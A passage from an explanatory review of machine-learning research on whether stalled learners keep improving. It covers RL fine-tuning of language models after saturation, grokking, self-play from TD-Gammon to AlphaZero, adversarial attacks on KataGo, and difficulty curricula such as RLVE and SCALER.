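The model could keep learning partly because it still made a few mistakes at an accuracy near 100%. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with a group of 8 rollouts for each copy. At a success rate of 0.99, about 10 of the 128 groups contain a mistake, and at 0.999 about one does. Wang and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, a term in the learning rule that encourages varied output. Without it, the model trained on the sail problem improved little on held-out problems after about step 150. The bonus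 raised the average held-out score by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts with more randomness added another 0.8.

The variety eventually became excessive, and by step 1,860 the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with meaningless text in several languages. But it still solved 74% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its solutions there remained readable.

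It is less clear that the model learned new mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained it with only the entropy bonus and no reward for right answers, its score on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from abilities the model already had but did not use reliably. Training on a saturated problem can bring out such abilities, but this does not show that it can teach new ones.

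Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured how much models gain before and after saturation. They trained models from the Qwen and Llama families, made by Alibaba and Meta, on eight problems drawn at random across difficulty levels. They counted training as saturated once the average reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows four of their results, in percentage points:

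| Model | Training problems | Test | Gain before saturation | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | MATH-500 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | AMC competition problems | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | Hard science questions | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | Quantum Lock puzzles | 10.1 | 7.1 |

The gains after saturation were usually much smaller, as in the first two rows. The last column probably overstates these gains because it uses the best later score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

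These results need not contradict the larger late gain from the geometry problem. The mathematics model took 302 steps to saturate on eight problems but fewer than 100 on one, so with eight problems, less of its learning was left to happen after saturation. Wang and colleagues also chose their two main problems because the model's accuracy on them had varied a lot in an earlier run, whereas Rahman and colleagues chose theirs at random.

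However, early saturation does not guarantee later gains. The Llama models reached full reward on the eight problems faster than the Qwen models but improved less on most held-out problems. Rahman and colleagues found that fast-saturating models often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it, and concluded that these models were memorising. When the team first trained Llama's base version on worked-out reasoning, it took longer to saturate and improved more on held-out problems, even with little training data. This improvement came from preparing the model differently, without making the later problems harder.

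A well-known example of late improvement on held-out problems is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported and named in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results. The networks first memorised the examples and did badly on the rest of the table. After many more passes over the same examples, they suddenly got the rest right.

One common explanation is weight decay, which is part of many learning rules and steadily shrinks the network's weights. It keeps acting after the network has memorised its examples, and it favours a general rule if that rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Later work has confirmed that weight decay and similar restraints strongly affect grokking.

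Wang and colleagues tested whether grokking explained their model's gains from training on one problem. The model scored 71.8% on MATH-500 when trained with only the reward-based part of the learning rule, and 71.4% when they added weight decay. Without the reward-based part, but with weight decay and a penalty for drifting from the original model, it scored only 39.0%. They concluded that the gains were not due to grokking. However, they compared the best scores from whole runs, so the results are less informative about the late gains alone.

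### Reusing solved problems

A model that no longer makes mistakes on a problem can be prompted to make them. *Save Your Saturated Data* tested this on 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all eight of its rollouts. The model is prompted to answer as a student with one subtle misconception would, and to reach a wrong final answer. Two of these solutions then replace two of the eight ordinary ones, so the group contains both correct and incorrect solutions and GRPO has a signal again.

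This raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.93 with plain GRPO to 31.53 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 38.74 to 41.22 for one with 4 billion. The smaller model's advantage persisted in three repeats, with an average of 32.04 compared with 29.38 for plain GRPO.

Solutions that follow from a misconception contain flawed reasoning for the learning rule to discourage. When the researchers instead took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, the rule discouraged sound reasoning, and both models did worse than with plain GRPO.

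The same study also included a loop that keeps adding newly solved problems to the pool for reuse. Every 10 steps, the model attempted the remaining training problems, and those it now solved in all eight rollouts joined the pool. The pool gained 443 problems in 80 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American competition, rose from 0.22 to 0.33, a gain of about three problems.

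This was a preliminary run without a control, so it does not show that the wrong solutions caused the rise. In the main experiment, plain GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 13.13% to 27.40%, even though it trained only on supposedly solved problems. The new method reached 25.52%, although its average across all eight benchmarks was higher. Plain GRPO could still learn because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row may still fail it sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 0.9 on a problem will solve it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

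Adding wrong solutions changes the experience that the model learns from, but it does not make the problems harder by the definition used here. The question stays the same, and the model would solve it just as often if asked normally. Asking for a wrong solution is a new task, but the learning rule treats the result as a failed attempt at the original problem.

Two other methods in the study come closer to raising the difficulty. One added irrelevant information to each problem, and the other made the model choose its words more randomly, which can lower its success rate on the same question. The extra information improved only the larger model, and the extra randomness improved only the smaller one. In these tests, good examples of mistakes were more useful than slightly harder versions of the same problems.

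The 80-step loop is less clear evidence because it did not test improvement on a fixed set of problems. Some of the problems added to the pool were new to the model's training, although they were no longer harder for the model, which solved them reliably by the time they were added.

### Who made the change?

Most of these changes were redesigns made from outside the system, like those of Khatri and colleagues. Researchers chose an older reference policy for the robots and set the language model to make 512 attempts per problem. A defender of the claim can therefore reply that a system left to itself would have stayed stuck, but this is a narrower claim that covers only systems nobody adjusts.

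Grokking and the late gains in the one-problem experiments are evidence against even that narrower claim. Nobody changed anything after the training scores levelled off. Engineers chose the entropy bonus and the weight decay before training began, and every learner needs some initial settings. However, both results concern only held-out scores.

The step-size plateau might not need an engineer either. In the toy problem, a rule fixed in advance can shrink the steps as training continues. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed in 1951 that such a rule can reach the solution despite the noise. The step sizes $\eta_t$ have to satisfy two conditions:

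$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the steps are large enough in total to reach the solution from any starting point. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Steps of $1/t$ meet both conditions. A learner that follows this schedule does not modify itself, because the rule never changes. The proof covers simple problems like this one, but not a neural network that controls a robot. Beukman and colleagues suggest changing the amount of data per update during training, but leave that for future work.

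The loop that reuses solved problems also ran without an engineer stepping in. The model wrote its own wrong solutions, and the program checked for newly solved problems on a fixed schedule. But there was no control run, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the loop. The loop's pool of problems also kept growing, whereas Wang and colleagues used a single problem throughout each run. Their models eventually stopped improving; they began to overfit after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem.

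## Does self-play supply harder challenges while the task stays the same?

In self-play, the learning rule stays the same while the opponent, a copy of the learner, improves as the learner does. In the experiments on stalled systems, researchers instead kept the problems the same and changed the learner.

If a Go program gains 100 Elo points, it wins 64% of its games against its old version, so that opponent's difficulty drops from 0.5 to 0.36. When the new version replaces the old one as the opponent, the difficulty returns to 0.5. Nobody has to design a harder opponent or judge when the program is ready for one. Rosseau and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which the organisms that keep up stay at a similar level and give each other about the right amount of challenge.

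### From backgammon to Go

Gerald Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from games he had played. In the early 1990s he switched to self-play with TD-Gammon, which estimated its chance of winning from each position and picked the move with the best estimate. After every move, it shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result.

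The first version of TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, started with only the rules, and after about 300,000 games against itself it played about as well as the best earlier programs. A later version, which also used features Tesauro had designed by hand and searched a short way ahead, trained on 1.5 million games and lost to Bill Robertie, one of the world's best players, by a single point over 40 games. Backgammon may suit self-play unusually well, because the dice keep taking the game into positions the program would not have chosen.

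Go has no dice. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced in 2017, started from random moves and used no human games. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its training repeats four steps:

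1. The network takes a position as input. It returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A search explores many continuations from that position. It favours moves that have a high probability, a high predicted value and few visits so far. The visits determine a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
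3. The program picks its move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It does the same for the other side until the game ends with a result $z$.
4. The learning rule adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The next games use the new weights.

The fourth step minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

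The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third is weight decay, scaled by a constant $c$. If the network gives a move a probability of 20% but half of the search's visits go to it, training pushes that probability towards 50%.

This works because the search usually finds much better moves than the network does alone. In a tournament between Go programs, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network can therefore learn from the search at every move, even in a game whose result it had predicted correctly. GRPO, by contrast, compares only the scores of whole rollouts.

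AlphaGo Zero replaced its training opponent only after a new version had beaten the best earlier one in at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version. The table shows how long the programs trained and what they achieved:

| Program | Self-play training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, later version | 1.5 million games | Lost to Robertie by 1 point over 40 games |
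| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 8 hours | Overtook AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 hours | Overtook Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Under 2 hours | Overtook Elmo |

AlphaGo Lee defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people improved by hand. AlphaZero's training times were short partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated its games. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had twice as many network blocks as the 3-day version, so the extra games may explain only part of its greater strength.

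Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so each trained program was still a narrow system. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong, but only the method was general.

Another experiment with AlphaGo Zero helps separate the effect of new games from other causes. The team trained the same kind of network to predict human experts' moves from a fixed collection of games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This fits the idea that a growing supply of challenges matters, but the two networks also learned from different targets, since one copied human moves and the other copied the results of a search.

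In the other experiment, the team trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and using a single network to predict both moves and results added about 600 more. These gains came because the team redesigned the network, without new games or stronger opponents.

### What more computation buys

The Elo scale makes it possible to calculate how much strength a program gains from more self-play. If one player is ahead by $\Delta$ points, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

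$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

Odds of two to one mean an expected score of two thirds, which corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}2 \approx 120$ points.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. As a rule of thumb, an agent with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games, a gain of 120 Elo points per doubling. The fitted curve is somewhat steeper, rising 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, or about 150 per doubling.

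Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a weaker effect in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. Playing strength grew in proportion to $C^{0.55}$, where $C$ is the computation spent on self-play. Doubling the computation therefore adds $400 \times 0.55 \times \log_{10}2 \approx 66$ Elo points.

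| Estimate | Elo points per doubling | Expected score against an agent with half the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, rule of thumb | 120 | 67% |
| Hex, fitted curve | 150 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 66 | 59% |

At the lower rate, an agent needs about 3.5 times its opponent's computation to have two-to-one odds of winning. Neumann and Gros do not know why the games differ. One possible reason is that Jones made his networks deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

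Jones points out that a very simple model also produces the two-thirds rule. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Training might similarly amount to sampling strategies and keeping the best, but Jones treats the agreement as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

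The steady gains end near perfect play. Jones's best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. The first player can always win at Hex, so when a perfect player faces a copy of itself, whichever goes first wins, and self-play can no longer supply a harder challenge. In Connect Four, the trend continued until the agents were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

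Larger boards delay this point. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect Hex by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board took roughly 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3. One graphics processor could still reach perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in about three hours.

Many agents stop improving long before perfect play because their networks are too small. When Neumann and Gros gave all their agents plenty of training, those with smaller networks levelled off at lower ratings. In Connect Four, doubling the number of weights raised an agent's rating by about 106 Elo points. A small network practises against an equally limited copy of itself, so self-play cannot supply a stronger opponent once the network stops improving.

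But a larger network does not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that playing strength in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, because agents trained with different settings became stronger.

The explanation may be how often each position comes up. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions. The larger Oware networks predicted results better than smaller ones in these late positions but worse in the openings. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose. Better predictions in late positions don't make up for worse ones in the openings, because a search can work out most endings without much help from the network.

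Self-play may contribute to this forgetting. The expected result from an opening position changes as both sides improve, while the result of a nearly finished game hardly changes. Neumann and Gros offer this only as a hypothesis, and removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

### Going round in circles

A program can beat every earlier version it plays and still make no overall progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock will switch to paper to beat its copy, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before, but the fourth is the same as the first. Developers who compared only consecutive versions would think the program was constantly improving. Elo ratings do not reveal the problem either because, as Jones notes, the scale assumes that such cycles do not occur.

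One remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that has faced all three moves equally often cannot gain by always choosing one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised versions of this method provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs do not cover a large network that trains for a limited time.

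AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of cycling. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles become less common in games like Go as players get better.

An opponent can also be too weak or too strong to teach the learner much. A copy of the learner avoids the worst mismatches, but researchers who use an outside opponent have to deal with them. Wang and colleagues trained a new network to beat a superhuman Go program. The network would have lost almost every game at first, so they started it against earlier, weaker versions of the program and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Even equal opponents may provide little information if nearly all their games end in a draw, as can happen in high-level chess.

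### KataGo's blind spots

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won 97% of its games, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to be much stronger than any human. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, which creates a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

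The attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

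Self-play may never correct such an error because both players share it. If neither copy recognises that the ring is in danger, the opponent won't attack it, and the mistake won't lose the game. Self-play can also leave basic gaps for a long time. Earlier, AlphaGo Zero had learned to read ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn this capturing sequence early.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. Over the following months, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it found a variation that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the contest with later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives some results from both studies. A visit is one step of KataGo's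 search, so more visits make KataGo stronger.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% (0 of 50 games) |
| May 2023, retrained | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
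| December 2023, retrained | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, retrained | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

Retraining improved KataGo, but mainly against the attacks it had practised. Tseng and colleagues tried to improve it further over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each frozen adversary. But after the last round, a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at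 4,096 visits, so the defence had some value.

The team also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. This version lost 78% of its games to a ring attack even with 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training itself causes the weakness, because playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They suggest training against many different agents instead, or finding attacks with less computation. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

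The adversary was a harder challenge for KataGo in the sense used here, because KataGo won only 3% of their games, compared with about half of its games against a copy of itself. Ordinary self-play had not supplied this challenge. An opponent that plays Go badly can therefore still be a much harder challenge for a particular system.

### An arms race in hide-and-seek

Self-play can produce new kinds of behaviour as well as better versions of old ones. The best-known example is a hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. Teams of simulated agents played in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored otherwise. Both sides could move objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

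Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, which the simulation's physics allowed.
6. The hiders locked the boxes before the seekers could move.

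The designers rewarded only hiding and finding, not building or using tools.

In the sixth and last stage that Baker and colleagues reported, the hiders were locking up the objects that the seekers had used to reach them, so the seekers may have had little left to try. The seekers could perhaps have found another trick with longer training, since the researchers had not expected the box riding. But an area with a few kinds of objects allows only a limited number of useful strategies, and more competition does not add new objects.

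### For or against the claim?

In self-play, each update to the opponent changes the mix of problems, so self-play doesn't test the claim on a fully fixed task. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing opponents that kept getting harder, so its success doesn't refute the strict claim. For the same reason, perfect play in Hex doesn't refute the ceiling claim.

Self-play does refute the related idea that people have to keep supplying harder tasks. AlphaZero became superhuman at three games with a fixed learning rule, without modifying itself or needing a designer to choose its next opponent. If only a new task counts as a harder challenge, AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that narrow systems need harder challenges or self-modification to keep improving.

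Under the broader definition used here, self-play is evidence that harder challenges help, but weak evidence that they are necessary. A direct test would train two identical programs, one against a frozen opponent and one against an improving copy, and compare them against other players. The nine rounds with KataGo come close to half of this test. Progress against each frozen adversary levelled off, and a new adversary gave KataGo more to learn. But winning over 95% of games against one weak opponent leaves little room for improvement. The experiment with four network designs is evidence that harder challenges are not necessary, because AlphaGo Zero's designers gained hundreds of Elo points by changing the network while using the same games.

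The claim that self-play supplies harder challenges is better supported. On small Hex boards, self-play produced stronger opponents until the agents played perfectly and could improve no further. In larger games, self-play can stop producing harder challenges long before perfect play, either because the network has reached its limit or because both copies have the same blind spot.

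## Does raising the difficulty in step with skill keep a system improving?

Self-play can only raise the difficulty of tasks that have an opponent. Sorting a list or solving an equation has none, so a trainer has to supply harder problems some other way. A curriculum is a rule that decides which problems a learner gets and in what order. The simplest kind moves from easy problems to harder ones.

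### Easy examples first

The idea of raising difficulty in step with skill comes from teaching. Researchers who train animals almost always build up a task in stages, and training often fails entirely without this, according to *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021). Jeffrey Elman concluded in 1993 that a neural network had to start small to learn a simple grammar, but Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed this in 1999.

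Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the mix of examples that the learner should finally master, and let $W_\lambda(z)$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of example $z$ at stage $\lambda$ of training. The mix at that stage is then

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the training mix becomes more varied and no example's weight falls. At $\lambda = 1$, every weight is 1 and the learner trains on the target mix. Such a curriculum changes how the learner is trained for a fixed task, but it adds no problems beyond that task.

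In one experiment, a network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It first trained on 10,000 easy images, which showed only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on 10,000 images with the full range of shapes. Training ran for at most 256 passes through the data, and the results were best when the first 128 used the easy images. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the extra examples do not explain the gain.

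Later tests were less encouraging. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. In their main test, they tried each of 180 schedules for gradually adding images to the training set with the easiest images first, with the hardest first and in random order. After the equivalent of 100 passes through the data, none of the orders had a significant advantage over ordinary training. Starting with easy images did help when training lasted only about one or five passes, or when some of the labels were wrong.

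Wu and colleagues also found that similar networks learn images in much the same order, even when the images are shuffled. This may be why a curriculum adds so little, since the networks already learn the easy examples first.

The order of problems probably matters more in reinforcement learning. Unlike a supervised learner, which sees the right answers, a reinforcement learner may learn nothing from a hard problem until it sometimes solves it.

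A well-known example is OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained its controller entirely in simulation. No simulation matches the real world exactly, so engineers often vary properties such as friction to make the controller cope with different conditions. The team's method, automatic domain randomisation, automated this variation and kept making the simulations harder. They report that this greatly improved the controller's transfer from simulation to the real hand. The task was still to solve the cube, but the conditions became both harder and more varied, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

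### A rule for raising the level

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, applied the idea to language models. They built 400 environments, each of which covers one kind of problem, such as sorting, Sudoku or integration. An environment contains a program that generates problems at any chosen difficulty level and a verifier that scores the answers. During training, each environment follows the same rule:

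1. Training starts at level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range.
3. Once the model has made at least 128 rollouts at the top level (8 problems with 16 rollouts each), the program checks how many were right.
4. If at least 90% were right, the top level rises by one. In either case, the count starts again from zero.
5. The range covers at most four levels, so from then on the bottom level rises together with the top one.

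In the sorting environment, the number of items in a list at level $d$ is roughly

$$N = 3 \times 1.1^d.$$

| Level | Numbers to sort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 352 |
| 100 | about 41,000 |

A model whose top level is 20 therefore practises on lists of about 15 to 20 numbers. Only a quarter of its problems come from the top level, so it needs about 32 problems on average before the program can raise the level again. The model has already reached 90% on the other three levels, but they can still be useful because most groups of 16 rollouts at that success rate contain both successes and failures.

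The verifier for sorting also gives partial credit. If a share $s$ of the numbers is in the right place, the reward is $s^{10}$, so an answer with 18 of 20 numbers in place earns 0.35. A group with no fully correct answer can therefore still provide a learning signal.

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. They compared the rising range with three fixed ranges (levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100). Within each fixed range, every level was equally likely throughout training. The main test used 4,000 held-out problems from levels 0 to 19.

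With difficulty limited to levels 0 and 1, the share of groups with differing rewards eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. In the sorting environment, both levels consist of lists of about three numbers, and a model that always sorts three numbers correctly has no mistakes left to learn from. The model had mastered its training task but could still improve on the test, which included lists several times as long.

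The range from 0 to 100 has the opposite problem. Half of its sorting problems have more than about 350 numbers, and only 21 of its 101 levels are at or below level 20. If the formula holds at every level, sorting problems from level 84 up are impossible, because the list contains more numbers than the 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) the model could write at most per rollout. The model still found some useful problems, but far fewer than with the rising range, and it did worse on the test.

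The range from 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because it matched the levels in the test. Even so, the rising range did about as well or better.

The fixed ranges that were too hard for the model to master in the available time never ran out of training signal completely. Problems that are out of reach at first can become learnable later, so a wide enough fixed mix can also prevent a stall. Raising the difficulty in step with skill helps mainly by wasting fewer attempts.

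A developer could find a good fixed range by trial and error, but this becomes impractical with many kinds of problem. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments at once, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range from 0 to 20 covered them all but consistently gave worse results. The environments still at level 0 also point to a weakness of the rule, which cannot lower the difficulty any further when a model cannot get 90% of the easiest problems right.

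*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that also favoured rising difficulty. The researchers trained two versions of a model to spell words backwards. One started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance over 20 steps exceeded 70%, while the other saw words of all lengths from the start. The first version learned faster and finished ahead, even on the longest words. Each version made only one pass through its training data, so the result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that curricula help when training is short.

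### Restarting a saturated model

One experiment in *RLVE* used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. The BroRL team got this model improving again on the same problems by increasing the number of rollouts. *RLVE* instead trained it on new problems of rising difficulty from all 400 environments.

After about 1,100 GPU-hours of training in the new environments, the model's average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, code and logic had risen by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the old training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points. The new environments did not imitate the benchmarks, so the model had to apply what it had learned to different kinds of problems.

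However, the experiment changed the difficulty and the variety of the problems at the same time. The training settings may also have differed, because the BroRL team supplied the model that had continued with the old training. The result shows that new training problems can make a stalled model improve again, but not that they have to be harder.

In the comparison with 256 environments, both versions trained on the same kinds of problem, and the one with rising difficulty did better. Adapting the difficulty therefore helps even when the variety stays the same.

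The second experiment varied the number of environments and used rising difficulty throughout. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and larger sets contained 16 and 256 environments. All four models tested did better with each larger set. The multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems at rising levels, so a lack of new or harder problems cannot explain why the models did worst with multiplication alone.

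But the test favoured models trained on varied problems. It used 50 kinds of problem that none of the models had trained on, and only at levels 0 to 4. A model trained only on multiplication was at a disadvantage, and the test did not measure how well it multiplies. The experiment is good evidence that variety helps a model handle unfamiliar problems, but it does little to show whether a narrow system needs variety to improve at its own task.

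### More environments, built automatically

In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to increase variety without building every environment by hand. They used a language model to turn programming-contest problems into environments, and checked the results by running several known solutions on the generated problems. This produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 problems.

SCALER changes the difficulty gradually and can also lower it. If $d_t$ is the current difficulty and $a_t$ is the share of right answers, the next difficulty is

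$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \beta\,(a_t - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the target success rate and $\beta$ sets the speed. The result always stays between zero and a maximum for that environment. A difficulty of 2.3 means that out of ten problems, seven come from level 2 and three from level 3.

The model trains on 64 environments at a time. SCALER replaces an environment if its difficulty has not trended upwards over the last 10 steps, or if the model has spent 5 steps in a row either getting everything wrong or at the maximum difficulty. Replaced environments go back into the pool, since the model may be able to learn from them later.

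Xu and colleagues compared this with RLVE and with two fixed collections of mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| MATH, 7,500 fixed problems | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath, 103,000 fixed problems | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| RLVE | 37.80 | 53.52 |
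| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

SCALER had the best averages, though not the best score on every benchmark. With the larger model, its average kept rising for more than 1,000 steps, while training on the fixed collections levelled off earlier. Performance fell when the team chose difficulty levels at random or when they stopped replacing environments, so both parts of the method seem to help.

The differences are small, however. With the smaller model, RLVE did worse than both fixed collections, and SCALER's lead over DeepMath was only 1.11 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to settings such as how long SCALER waits before dropping environments that are too hard or already at their maximum, but when they raised that wait from 5 steps to 10, its average fell to 38.12, below both fixed collections.

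They also trained with 8, 64, 512 and all 2,739 environments, and benchmark scores rose with each increase. Even with only 8 environments, the larger model kept reaching higher difficulty levels in them, so it was still improving at its few training tasks, although more environments would have raised its benchmark scores further.

### A longer list or a different problem?

Xu and colleagues warn that "difficulty variation is not equivalent to diversity". For example, a longer list makes the same problem harder, while division is a different kind of problem. Problems from one environment share a limited set of patterns, however large they get, so learning can still plateau once the model has mastered those patterns.

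Harder instances, such as longer lists to sort, can make a model's rare mistakes visible. Suppose a model places each number correctly with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. It then sorts a list of 20 numbers correctly 98% of the time, and only 27% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both right and wrong answers. With 200 numbers, it succeeds 82% of the time, and 96% of groups contain both.

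But each rollout is also ten times as long, so using longer lists to find the same mistakes doesn't save compute. Longer lists are more useful if they cause new kinds of mistakes. For example, a model that can sort 20 numbers without working step by step may lose track of its position in a list of 200 and need a more systematic method.

The kind of challenge a narrow system needs depends on its task. For a system judged only on sorting, harder instances are probably enough for a long time. The sorting and multiplication experiments support this, because the rising range alone matched or beat a fixed range designed around the test. Competition mathematics is also a single task by the definition used here, but it includes algebra, geometry and other subjects. Harder equations alone are unlikely to teach a system everything it needs, so even a narrow system can need variety within its task.

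Problems from outside the task can also help. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model only on algorithmic puzzles, its score rose from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. But training on algebra lowered the score on a set of visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Outside problems seem to help when they share skills with the target task, but it is hard to know in advance whether they do.

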